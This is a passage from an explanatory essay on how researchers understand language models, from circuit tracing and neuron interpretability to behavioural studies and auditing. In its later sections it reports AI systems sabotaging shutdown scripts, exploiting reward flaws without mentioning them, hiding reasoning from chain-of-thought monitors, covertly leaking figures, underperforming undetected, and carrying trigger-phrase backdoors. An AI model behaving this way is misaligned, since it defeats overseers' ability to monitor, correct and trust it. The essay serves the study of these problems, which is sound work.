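Anthropic published a method for finding such connections in two papers in March 2025. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues described it in *Circuit Tracing*, and Lindsey and colleagues applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then one of Anthropic's smaller current models, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. For a single prompt, the method works as follows:

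1. The researchers train a transcoder, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder but predicts what the feed-forward layers will output from what they receive. The one for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to that layer and all later ones.
2. They run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns, meaning how much each position attends to each other position. They then build a copy in which the transcoder's features take the place of the feed-forward layers and the attention patterns stay fixed at the recorded values.
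3. The transcoder makes errors, so they add the difference between its output and the real output at every position and layer. The copy now gives exactly the same answer as the model on this prompt.
4. With attention fixed, the input to each feature is a plain sum of contributions from earlier features, tokens and error terms. Each contribution is the activity of the source multiplied by the weight of the path between the two. These contributions are the arrows of the attribution graph.
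5. The researchers remove the arrows that hardly affect the answer, merge features with similar meanings into groups and label the groups by hand.
6. Finally, they suppress or strengthen a group of features in the original model and check whether later features and the answer change as the graph predicts.

The sixth step is essential because the graph describes the copy rather than the model. The error terms guarantee that the copy gives the same output as the model for the prompt, but not that it computes that output in the same way.

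### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues gave the model the prompt "calc: 36+59=", and it answered 95. To interpret the features, they plotted each one's activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, the same problems used for the two adding machines. A feature that depends only on the size of the total appears as a diagonal band, and one that depends on the last digits appears as a regular grid of points.

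The graph for 36 + 59 has two main parallel paths. One works with approximate sizes. Features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activate a feature for that combination, which activates a feature for totals near 92. The other path works with last digits. Features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" activate a feature for adding two such numbers, which activates a feature for totals that end in 5. Near the output, the two paths combine to produce 95, the number close to 92 that ends in 5.

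The model doesn't need to carry a one to do this, because as long as the estimate is good to within a range of less than ten, only one number in the range has the right last digit. This method differs from both of our adding machines but shares something with each. The model appears to look up the last digit, as the table machine does for whole sums, and it handles the last digit separately from the rest, as the carrying machine does.

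When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it said that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens, as children learn to do at school. The table machine that printed working for its customers also gave correct arithmetic that was not how it had reached the answer. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition from explanations people had written, but had to find its own way of doing addition during training. Some carrying might still happen in parts of the model that the graph leaves out, but the two paths are enough to account for the answer.

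The feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 was also active in texts with no explicit sum. In one text, the model had to predict the year a journal article was published from its volume number, which requires adding that number to the year before the journal began. The explanation is more convincing because the feature had the same role in a setting that nobody had in mind when labelling it.

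The researchers report that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even then, they say, a graph captures only a small part of what the model does on the prompt, and takes a few hours to understand for prompts of tens of words. Without the error terms, their copy of a smaller, 18-layer research model had the same most likely next token as the original in about half of cases.

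Another serious omission is that the graphs treat attention patterns as fixed. For "The dogs in the garden", a graph could show that information about "dogs" reaches the last position and makes "are" more likely, but not why the attention head attended to "dogs" instead of another word. For that prompt, this choice is most of what needs explaining. The graphs also leave out features that are inactive because something else suppressed them, and a graph for one prompt may not apply to another.

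Other groups have also used the method. Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, tried it on an already known mechanism in *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*. Goodfire later published the main challenge to the idea that researchers need a dictionary or a transcoder.

### The return to neurons

Training a second network takes a lot of computation and introduces its own errors, so it is worth doing only if the original neurons can't be interpreted. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that circuits made of neurons can be as small and as faithful as circuits made of features from a sparse autoencoder. For subject–verb agreement, about a hundred neurons were enough to control the model's behaviour. Han and colleagues disabled about 1,800 neurons, but they were not looking for the smallest sufficient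 set.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, argue that earlier studies paid too much attention to what activates a neuron and too little to what the neuron then does. Whatever activates it, a neuron always adds a multiple of the same output vector to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active both for a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. It makes the word "John" more likely in both cases, though the two subjects seem unrelated. An automatic description of the inputs that activate this neuron does not mention John. In the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

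They also found that getting a model to make a mistake about a single fact usually required changing many neurons, which generally stood for concepts related to the fact. So a fact can be spread over many neurons even if each one is readable, and anyone who wants to know how the model recalls the fact still has to work out how those neurons produce it together.

### Cammarata's estimate

Goodfire's challenge began in October 2026 with Nick Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which he calls a working hypothesis. Goodfire has a commercial interest in whether the hypothesis is right, because it sells interpretability products and, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, held talks with OpenAI about an acquisition or partnership. But Cammarata is also arguing against conclusions he helped establish as one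 of the first researchers to study InceptionV1.

His headline number concerns neuron poles. Most recent language models, including the ones he studied, use gated neurons, which compute two sums of their inputs, a gate g and a value u, and output

SiLU(g) · u, where SiLU(g) = g / (1 + e^(−g))

SiLU(g) is close to g when g is large and positive, and close to zero when g is very negative, so the gate acts roughly as a switch. The value of u can be positive or negative. A positive output adds the neuron's output vector to the residual stream, and a negative one subtracts it. Gerstner and Schütze (2026), in *GLUScope*, point out that the four possible combinations of the signs of g and u can have quite different functions. Cammarata treats the positive and negative outputs of a neuron as two poles and asks what each is for.

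In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, he estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and about 2–4% are not yet understood. This is a large change from 2023, when Anthropic's researchers rated neurons in a small one-layer model on a scale from 0 to 14 and the median neuron scored 0. An OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found that about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable by its most generous measure.

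Counting poles makes the figure look a little better than counting neurons would. If 90% of poles have one main job, then both poles have one main job in between 80% and 90% of neurons, and even those neurons may have two unrelated jobs, one for each sign. The model has about 1.6 million neurons, or 3.3 million poles, so the 2–4% that nobody understands would be between 65,000 and 130,000 poles.

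The percentage depends on how one defines a job, as Cammarata admits. A neuron that responds to the Titanic also responds weakly to stories about other voyages and to steam engines, so it has several related jobs if weak responses count and one if they don't. Some responses seemed unrelated only because of the tools' limitations. When the Titanic neuron was active in an unexpected place, it was often because "boat" was about to come next, which a tool that looks only at earlier words will miss. Cammarata thinks why a neuron's jobs ended up together matters more than how many it has.

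Under the superposition hypothesis, unrelated features end up sharing a neuron more or less by chance, because they rarely occur at the same time. Cammarata thinks instead that a neuron starts by detecting one feature and then extends to others, which he calls recursive generalization. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last stages would call the neuron polysemantic. Both explanations predict neurons that detect several features, but only Cammarata's predicts a chain of small steps between them. He has retrained models to watch their neurons develop, and says he has seen such chains everywhere he has looked.

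He also reinterprets the cases that had made superposition seem convincing. According to a summary in *Media Monitor* (2026) of an MIT Technology Review article on the essay, he now thinks the cat-and-car neuron was responding to a V shape that cats and cars share. In another case, he and Chris Olah had found a car feature that seemed to spread across several dog neurons, and they assumed that later neurons recombined it. Cammarata now says that no later neuron uses that combination. He blames the confusing last layer of InceptionV1 on the model's architecture. After he made improvements that later models also use, without changing the model's size or training data, he could easily interpret 99–100% of the neurons in that layer. He also trained versions that differed in size by a factor of 300. Those with fewer neurons used broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, rather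 than mixing unrelated things.

This last experiment is the most direct evidence against superposition, because superposition is supposed to result from a shortage of neurons. But the experiment used image models, and language models have to handle a much wider range of subjects.

Some overlap is also unavoidable in a language model, whatever its neurons do. Each layer of Qwen3-32B has 25,600 neurons, which all write to vectors of 5,120 numbers. At most 5,120 directions can be at right angles to one another, so many of the neurons' output vectors must overlap, and a later neuron that reads from the residual stream picks up interference. If Cammarata is right, researchers don't need dictionaries for neurons, but superposition still matters for the connections between them.

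### Three tests of readable neurons

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., November 2026) reports experiments that follow up on the essay, using Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that, like Kimi K3, sends each token to a few blocks of neurons. Cammarata is one of the paper's five authors.

Tigges and colleagues first asked how many neurons matter for a given token. The experts that handle a token have 4,096 neurons in each layer. When the researchers kept the 320 most active ones and set the other 92.2% to zero, the model's loss rose by 2.9%. They measured this rise against the intact model, which is a more demanding comparison than measuring against a model with all its activations deleted.

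By Bushnaq's rough conversion above, even a 2.9% rise in loss is equivalent to cutting the training compute to a bit more than half. That is still much better than the equivalent for GPT-4's dictionary, which was 10% of the compute. The dictionary also had to rebuild the activations from its own entries, while the neuron test keeps the real values of the most active neurons and deletes only values that were already small. The neuron test therefore shows that an explanation can concentrate on the strongest activations, but it does not test any particular explanation.

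Tigges and colleagues then studied what the neurons do by tracing which earlier parts of the model activate a neuron and which later parts use its output. They grouped cases that rely on the same connections into modes. Most neurons had either one mode or one that mattered far more than the others. Exceptions include a neuron for Colorado with a rare second mode for tornadoes.

For the remaining tests, AI agents experimented on neurons and wrote short descriptions of them. Each test uses the descriptions in a different way:

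| Test | What a judge model or agent does with the description | Result | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Predicts whether the neuron will be active in a passage | 95% correct | Random text |
| Simulation | Predicts how active it will be at each token, when it is strongly active | 73% of damage repaired | The most that could be repaired |
| Writing | Composes text to activate the neuron | Stronger activity than any in the corpus | 10 billion tokens of text |

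Detection is fairly easy when the judge only has to tell passages that activate a neuron from random text. If a neuron responds to the Titanic, a judge given the description "the Titanic" will easily tell passages about the ship from random web pages, but might be wrong about passages on other ships. If half the test passages activate the neuron and half don't, guessing would be right 50% of the time. In ordinary use, passages that activate a neuron are much rarer. Suppose they make up 1% of 10,000 passages, and the judge is right 95% of the time about both kinds. It will pick 95 of the 100 passages that activate the neuron, but also 495 of the 9,900 that don't, so only about 16% of its picks will be right.

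Simulation is harder, because the description has to predict numbers. The researchers remove a neuron, which does some damage to the model's predictions, and then put simulated activations in its place. The score is

(damage without the neuron − damage with the simulation) / (damage that could be repaired)

Suppose removing the neuron raises the loss by 0.010, and 0.008 of this is repairable. A score of 73% means the simulation repairs about 0.006. The remaining 0.004 is small, but it comes from simulating one neuron while all the others work normally. If someone simulated all the neurons at once, each would receive slightly wrong inputs from the ones before it, and the errors could add up, as the unexplained terms did in Gross and colleagues' proofs.

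### Replies to Goodfire

Tigges and colleagues measured sparsity in only one model, so inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the measurement on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion weights. inneratom-ai measured how many neurons each model needs on each token to keep its loss from rising by more than 2.9%. In all four families of models without separate experts, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so it needs about 20 times as many as the smallest.

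| Family | Weights | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

So as models get larger, a smaller share of their neurons matters for each token, but the number that matters grows. Even with a perfect one-line description of every neuron, reading the descriptions of the 286,000 that matter for one token in the largest Gemma 3 model would take more than three days at one per second. The growth in number may be slightly exaggerated, because larger models have a lower loss, which makes a 2.9% allowance smaller in absolute terms. Many of the neurons may also do nearly the same thing, in which case researchers could describe them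 in groups.

The result for Goodfire's own model also depends on what one counts. Each layer has a shared expert that processes every token, and Tigges and colleagues left it alone. It has 512 neurons, and including them changes the share of neurons kept from 7.8% to

(320 + 512) / (4,096 + 512) ≈ 18%

When inneratom-ai ranked all the neurons together, the model needed 12% of them to stay within the limit.

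Neurons in mixture-of-experts models may look selective partly because of how these models route tokens. A neuron in an expert only receives the tokens that the model sends to that expert, so it can look selective because the model has already sorted its input. In two such models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Goodfire's model may be different, since how it assigns tokens to experts depends much less on which token it is processing.

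Another reply is that descriptions may work on common kinds of text because the text itself makes it fairly obvious what the model will do. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) argues that a theory of a model should be useful in unfamiliar situations, because people want interpretability mainly to anticipate behaviour that nobody has seen before. A simple check is whether an explanation predicts the model's behaviour better than just reading the prompt would. The post suggests testing neurons on patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself, on gibberish, on strange tokens known to cause odd behaviour, and on prompts meant to get around the model's safety training. A description of the Colorado neuron based on typical texts would probably leave out tornadoes, and for safety that rare response may be the important one.

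MIT Technology Review collected reactions from other researchers for an article titled "We were looking at it wrong", which *Media Monitor* summarises. Chris Potts of Stanford University thinks Cammarata's essay is little more than a guess and leaves the underlying problems as hard as they were. He said this in October, before Tigges and colleagues published measurements that make the essay less of a guess. His point about the underlying problems is no weaker, because the measurements are about single neurons and the hard problems are mostly about how neurons work together. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the big picture. Cammarata told the magazine that some people had taken his claims too far and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

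Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, which created AlgZoo, objected that researchers understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field.

### Naming the parts and explaining the computation

Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% can both be right because they measure different things. Cammarata's figure is the share of parts whose main job someone can name, while Hilton's is the share of the model's inner workings that anyone can account for.

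A name conveys very little about a neuron's weights. A neuron in Qwen3-32B has 5,120 weights each for its gate, its value and its output vector. At 16 bits per weight, that is about 246,000 bits. A ten-word description contains perhaps 100 bits, or 0.04% of that. Hilton arrived at his estimate differently, and this comparison understates the value of a description, because many of the bits in the weights are surely noise. But it shows that someone could accurately name every neuron in a model and still explain almost nothing about why its weights have the values they do, or what would happen if they were different.

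Nanda and colleagues' formulas covered about 85% of the neurons in a small network that does modular addition. By Cammarata's standard, that network is nearly as clean as Qwen3-32B, yet researchers still dispute one step of its algorithm.

The two figures also bear on different notions of understanding. Good names help a researcher find the parts relevant to a behaviour and guess what will happen if they are switched off. They are less helpful for stating the algorithm, which requires knowing how the parts combine, and they offer no assurance about rare inputs, because a name describes what a neuron does most often. A stricter test of the optimistic view would be to simulate all of a model's neurons at once from their descriptions and then convert the resulting loss into an equivalent amount of training compute, as Bushnaq did for dictionaries.

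## Understanding a model from its behaviour and its training

Some researchers try to understand a model without examining its neurons. They ask what the model will do, under what conditions, and what in its training caused that behaviour. They consider the model understood to the extent that they can answer these questions for cases they haven't seen yet. In Marr's scheme, this is mostly work at the computational level. He et al. think that level is perhaps the primary one, although research on neural networks has concentrated on the other two. They repeat Marr's comparison that anyone who wants to know how birds fly should start with aerodynamics, not with what feathers are made of.

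The approach is also practical for outsiders, who can't see the weights of most leading models but can create an account and send them prompts.

### Errors predicted from the training objective

A list of a model's successes and failures doesn't explain them. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known attempt to predict a model's failures from its training, and it draws an analogy with birds. Clark's nutcracker buries thousands of seeds a year and has to find them again months later. It does better on tests of spatial memory than the scrub jay, a relative that depends less on buried food. A biologist who knew only how the two species feed could have predicted this difference. GPT-4 was trained mainly to predict the next word of internet text, so McCoy and colleagues predicted that it would do better when the right answer is a likely piece of text, even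 in tasks where likelihood has nothing to do with the answer.

Decoding a shift cipher is such a task. The sender moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, and the reader moves it back, which is equally easy whatever the message. Bayes' rule shows how likelihood could get in anyway:

P(answer | cipher text) ∝ P(cipher text | answer) · P(answer)

For an exact decoder, the first factor is 1 for the right answer and 0 for all others, so the second factor makes no difference. But suppose a model that handles the letters only approximately finds that they favour an odd but correct sentence over a fluent wrong one by 1,000 to 1, while the fluent sentence is 10,000 times as common in English. The model would then favour the wrong sentence by 10 to 1. The formula also suggests that the likelihood of the input should matter less, because the input is the same for every candidate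 answer.

GPT-4 behaved roughly as predicted:

| Task for GPT-4 | What varied | Accuracy when likely or common | Accuracy when unlikely or rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding a shift cipher | The answer | 51% | 13% |
| Reversing a list of words | The answer | 97% | 53% |
| Encoding a shift cipher | The input | 21% | 11% |
| Translating into Pig Latin | The version of the task | 42% | 23% |

The last row concerns a separate prediction, that models do better on common tasks than on rare ones of equal difficulty. The cipher with a shift of 13 is over 100 times as common on the internet as the one with a shift of 12. GPT-4 perfectly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" from the common cipher. Given the same sentence in the rare cipher, it produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." This output is fluent and has the right number of words, with "not" in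 the right place, but most of the other words are wrong.

A year later, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the tests on o1, an early model that OpenAI trained to reason at length before answering. It did much better overall, but its accuracy on ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. It did nearly as well on rare tasks as on common ones, but the gap widened when the tasks got harder, for example when o1 had to sort words that all began with "i" into reverse alphabetical order. It formed acronyms from the second letters of words almost as accurately as from the first letters (99.9% against 100%), but used far more reasoning tokens for the second letters.

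GPT-4 and o1 are now old, so these accuracies are no guide to current models. The studies are better evidence for the method, since people who had never seen GPT-4's weights predicted where it would fail before testing it. The method gave a less definite prediction for o1. McCoy and colleagues wrote that training for reasoning might weaken the effect or leave it in place, so either result would have fitted. They conclude that an analysis has to consider every kind of optimisation a model has gone through. Current models go through several, and a theory that leaves out how strong each one is will often allow opposite predictions.

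### A short recipe and a long result

In 2019 Kording, who had co-written the microprocessor study, and Timothy Lillicrap made a more general case for studying training. They pointed out that a program that learns to recognise objects takes fewer than 100 lines of code, while the network it produces has millions of weights. Such a network is much easier to understand through the code that produces it than through its weights. They conjectured that the same is true of brains, whose rules of learning and development may be far simpler than the adult brain, and suggested that neuroscientists should study those rules more.

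The code is only part of the recipe, though. Olmo 3 32B was also trained on trillions of tokens, and most of its knowledge about the world must come from that text. A simple recipe can also produce unforeseen results. Nanda and colleagues knew exactly how their modular-addition network had been trained, including all of its data, but they still had to analyse its internals to find the circles.

What the recipe predicts very well is the average loss. Researchers call the formulas for this scaling laws. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a famous one in 2022:

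L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

Here N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens, and 1.69 is the loss that would remain no matter how large both became. For a model with 32 billion weights and 5.5 trillion tokens, the formula gives 1.69 + 0.11 + 0.11 = 1.91, and doubling the tokens lowers this to about 1.89. The constants are specific to the text that Hoffmann and colleagues used, so Olmo 3's real loss will differ. Developers rely on such formulas for planning. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth as much computation.

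But the average loss can hide almost any particular behaviour. Suppose a certain kind of token comes up once in a million tokens, and training raises the probability that the model gives the right one from 1% to 99%. The loss on those tokens falls from 4.61 to 0.01, but the average loss falls by only 0.0000046, about 1/4,000 of the reduction from doubling the data.

Trends in particular abilities can also reverse. In the same report, OpenAI described a test in which models judge whether a bet was sensible, regardless of how it turned out. Among earlier models, larger ones did worse, but GPT-4 did very well.

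To learn which part of the training causes a behaviour, researchers can change the training data and compare the results. In 2025, Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers requests for code with insecure code, without mentioning the security holes. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of questions, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, for example saying that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o almost never did.

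Betley and colleagues tested whether insecure code alone caused the hostile answers by training models on a second data set. The code was just as insecure, but the user had asked for it to be, for instance for a class on computer security. These models did not give the hostile answers. So the cause was something about giving insecure code to a user who hadn't asked for it, rather than the insecure code itself.

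Behavioural researchers want this kind of explanation. It identifies the cause in the training data, which helps a developer choose the next data set, and nobody would have got it from a scaling law. It doesn't explain why a habit in coding should spread to opinions about humanity.

### Why Gemini 2.5 Pro resisted shutdown

Behavioural methods can also show which feature of a situation causes a behaviour. The nonprofit Palisade Research built an environment in which a model works through a series of maths problems on a computer. Partway through, the model receives a warning that moving on to the next problem will shut down the computer. The model can find and alter the shutdown script, and several models sometimes did so and then continued the problems. This looked like evidence that models try to preserve themselves.

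In 2025, Rajamanoharan and Nanda investigated this behaviour in Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both were on the company's interpretability team, but they started by reading the model's chain of thought, which contained little about survival. Gemini seemed to treat the maths problems as its main job and the shutdown as an obstacle to finishing them. The instructions had not made clear whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown should take priority.

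This led to a hypothesis they could test without looking inside the model. If Gemini was resisting because of unclear priorities, clearer instructions should stop the resistance, but if it was trying to stay switched on, it would still have the same reason to resist. They added a statement that allowing a shutdown took priority over any task, including the maths problems, and the resistance disappeared. The same change worked for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini.

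Rajamanoharan and Nanda explained what the behaviour depended on and how to stop it, and gave good reason to doubt the more alarming interpretation. The chain of thought gave them the idea, but they tested it by changing the instruction, so their conclusion doesn't depend on whether the chain of thought accurately recorded the model's processing.

Their result may not hold for other wordings. Palisade later found that several models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism even when the instructions explicitly forbade it. How often this happened depended on the instruction's wording and its position in the prompt. A developer therefore can't conclude from one well-written prompt that a model will accept shutdown in general.

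### What behaviour leaves open

Even perfect obedience in these tests could come from more than one mechanism, just as correct sums could come from looking up answers in a table or from carrying digits. For example, a model might resist shutdown to keep itself running, but only when it could pass this off as a misunderstanding of its orders. Clear instructions would remove that excuse, so it would comply in every test. This is far-fetched for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but would be less so for a more capable model, especially one that can recognise tests.

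More testing is of limited help. If a model sabotages a shutdown with probability p, the chance of seeing no sabotage in 100 independent runs is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. This is about 5% when p is 3%, so 100 clean runs only show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below about 3%. A thousand clean runs lower that limit to about 0.3%, but only for prompts like those tested.

Betley and colleagues showed that a model's behaviour on tested prompts can be a very poor guide to its behaviour on others. In one version of their experiment, they trained a model to write insecure code only when the user's message contained a trigger phrase. Its answers to other questions looked normal without the phrase but turned hostile when it was included. An evaluator who didn't know the phrase could have run a very large number of tests without discovering the hostile behaviour.

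Reading a model's reasoning can help predict what it would do in other cases, but only if the reasoning contains signs of that behaviour.

### Reasoning that leaves out the cause

In 2025, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic measured how often a model's written reasoning mentions information that influenced its answer. They asked models multiple-choice questions, then asked the same questions with a hint in the prompt, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. When a model switched to the answer in the hint, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it in 25% of cases on average, and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that included it, so lack of space doesn't explain the omissions.

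Researchers also trained models in environments where a flaw in the scoring gave points for wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the flaw on more than 99% of prompts. In five of the six environments, they mentioned it in their reasoning less than 2% of the time, so anyone relying on that reasoning would have missed nearly all of the cheating there.

Developers can make this worse by accident. If a model's reasoning affects its reward in training, the model may learn to write reasoning that looks good rather than informative. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Claude Mythos Preview's reasoning was exposed to the reward signal in about 8% of training episodes, and that this was at least the second such incident. The model's reasoning is not necessarily misleading, but it is weaker evidence than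 it would have been without this exposure.

Sometimes the reasoning does state a cause, but it is hard to know whether to believe it. Anthropic investigated an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 worked hard to place a harmful package on PyPI, the public site that supplies most Python software. The model wrote repeatedly that it believed it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was on the real internet. Its processing may have depended on that mistaken belief, or writing the belief down may just have made the next step easier to justify. Which explanation is right matters a great deal for what to fix, but what the model wrote is consistent with both.

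### More work with less writing

Until recently, developers could say that these omissions were exceptions. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI described its models' reasoning as "generally interpretable and easy to monitor", but the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a substantial decline.

OpenAI's tests resemble the hint experiments. OpenAI gives a record of Astra's work to another model, called the monitor, and asks it a question, such as whether a change to the prompt influenced Astra's answer. The score depends on both missed cases and false alarms, so a monitor can't do well by flagging everything. When the monitor could see only the task and the chain of thought, it did worse with Astra than with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol at most lengths of reasoning.

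Most of the difference arose because Astra wrote less. Its reasoning was often short, sometimes empty, and left out or played down information the monitor needed. The gap narrowed when the reasoning was longer, but not in every case. In one test with health questions, a change to the prompt shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning justified them in a way that looked independent of the change. In coding tasks that could only be passed by getting around a constraint, Sol tended to write that it was bypassing the constraint, whereas Astra often described the same trick as ordinary reorganisation of the code. OpenAI doesn't think this is necessarily deliberate.

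Astra can also do much more with written reasoning switched off. Researchers measure this ability with a time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that a model completes 50% of the time. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould and Woodruff found that the horizon without a chain of thought had doubled roughly every year. Their median forecast, based on models up to April 2026, was that it could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and would reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

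Astra came out in September 2026. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* ran it on the same tasks and estimated that its horizon was probably 15 to 40 minutes, so it may have arrived about three years early. The estimate is rough because Astra solves nearly everything in the collection. Leaving out the tests that are too easy for it gives 9.2 minutes, which is probably too low. The UK AI Security Institute independently estimated 30 minutes, using only mathematics tasks.

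The finding extends beyond OpenAI. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without verbalising its reasoning.

Astra also has more control over what it writes in its reasoning. OpenAI gave models problems along with instructions about their reasoning, such as to avoid certain words. When the reasoning was between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, Astra followed the instruction 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5. One instruction was to think about anything except the question, which asked for the official known as the "masked man on the white horse". Astra's reasoning described sunlight on a wooden desk and a mug near the window, but it still answered correctly.

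Nobody knows exactly why this happened. OpenAI is fairly confident that it did not put significant direct pressure on the reasoning in training, and it has found that control increased along with what Astra can do without writing. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki: "our ability to rely on CoT monitoring is progressively diminishing."

### The case for going on reading

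Defenders of written reasoning as evidence reply that a model can use a simple hint, such as a professor's opinion, without working anything out, so it may have nothing to write down. Later in 2025, the evaluator METR repeated the experiment with hints too complicated to use without working something out. The reasoning then nearly always showed that the model had used the hint.

When a transformer processes a token, information can only move up through the layers, so the number of layers limits how many dependent steps it can do in one pass. To feed a result from the top layer back to the bottom, the model has to write a token and read it again. In a model with 64 layers, a thousand tokens of reasoning allow a chain of up to 64,000 layers. If a task needs more sequential steps than one pass can hold, some of the information the model uses must go through the text.

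The information that goes through need not be readable by people, and it need not be all the information that mattered. But OpenAI found no evidence that Astra can hide reasoning it needs inside unrelated text. Astra could write about the desk and the mug because it could answer that question without writing anything. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) suggests that the risk of evasion may therefore be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

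This is less reassuring because that category is growing so fast. The argument from layers implies that unwritten reasoning has a limit, but it doesn't establish where the limit is, and a model could do a fair amount of harm with work that would take a person half an hour. The limit also depends on the model's design, since a model that runs the same layers several times before it writes a token can fit in a longer chain of reasoning. *Astra is hard to monitor* mentions that OpenAI uses such a design, called recurrent depth, though OpenAI is quite confident that changes in architecture don't account for Astra's greater control over its reasoning.

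Another reply is that behavioural research never depended on believing what a model writes. McCoy and colleagues got their predictions from the training objective, and Betley and colleagues got their explanation by comparing data sets. Rajamanoharan and Nanda did use the chain of thought, but only to come up with a hypothesis, which they then tested by changing the prompt. Researchers found even the omissions through behaviour, by adding a hint and seeing the answer change. As models write less, researchers lose an easy source of hypotheses and will more often have to guess what to test, but the tests still work.

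Monitors can also watch what a model does. OpenAI's monitor did better with Astra than with Sol when it saw only their actions and final answers. On some health questions, this was because Astra's final answers more often acknowledged what had influenced them. In a test where the models had to leak confidential figures in secret, Astra was easier to catch because it usually hid the figures in conspicuous blocks of code, while Sol used subtler methods, such as the first letters of lines. This second reason is less encouraging, because a later model may be better at hiding what it does.

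A monitor can usually flag highly destructive actions without seeing the model's reasoning. It is much harder to tell from actions alone whether a model that does badly on a test lacks the ability or is holding back. When OpenAI instructed Astra to hold back, the model could do so without alerting even the monitors built to detect this.

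## Audits and other practical tests of partial understanding

If a model can deliberately underperform on a test without revealing this in its words or actions, evidence of this may have to come from inside the model. An auditor needs a reliable answer to one question, such as whether the model is pursuing a goal that nobody intended, rather than a complete account of the model. Researchers can check whether incomplete evidence is good enough by training a model to conceal something and seeing which auditors can find it.

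### One planted goal and four teams

In 2025 Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran such a test, called an auditing game, on a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Part of a chatbot's training uses a reward model, a second network that scores its answers in place of human raters. The researchers trained this version of Haiku to do whatever it predicted reward models would score highly, whether or not this helped the user.

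Training began with invented documents about an Oxford study that never took place. The documents listed 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as rating recipes higher if they include chocolate and rating responses lower if they advise seeing a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal why.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing any of this. The three teams with access to its weights and training data all found the goal, using methods that included sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and unusual prompts. The fourth team could only send prompts and did not find the goal.

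Because that team had neither the weights nor the data, the game can't show which of the two mattered. Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* describes a rerun with AI agents, which can start over as often as needed, while people can play only once. A single agent won 13% of the time, and pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. Interpretability tools and data search were both key to winning.

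But the sparse autoencoder in that rerun had learned its dictionary from the same data as the model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) points out that agents failed when they got a dictionary trained without the invented documents. The successful dictionary may have been mostly an indirect way to search for incriminating text. That would still help a developer, who has the training data, but it would help less with a goal that no document describes.

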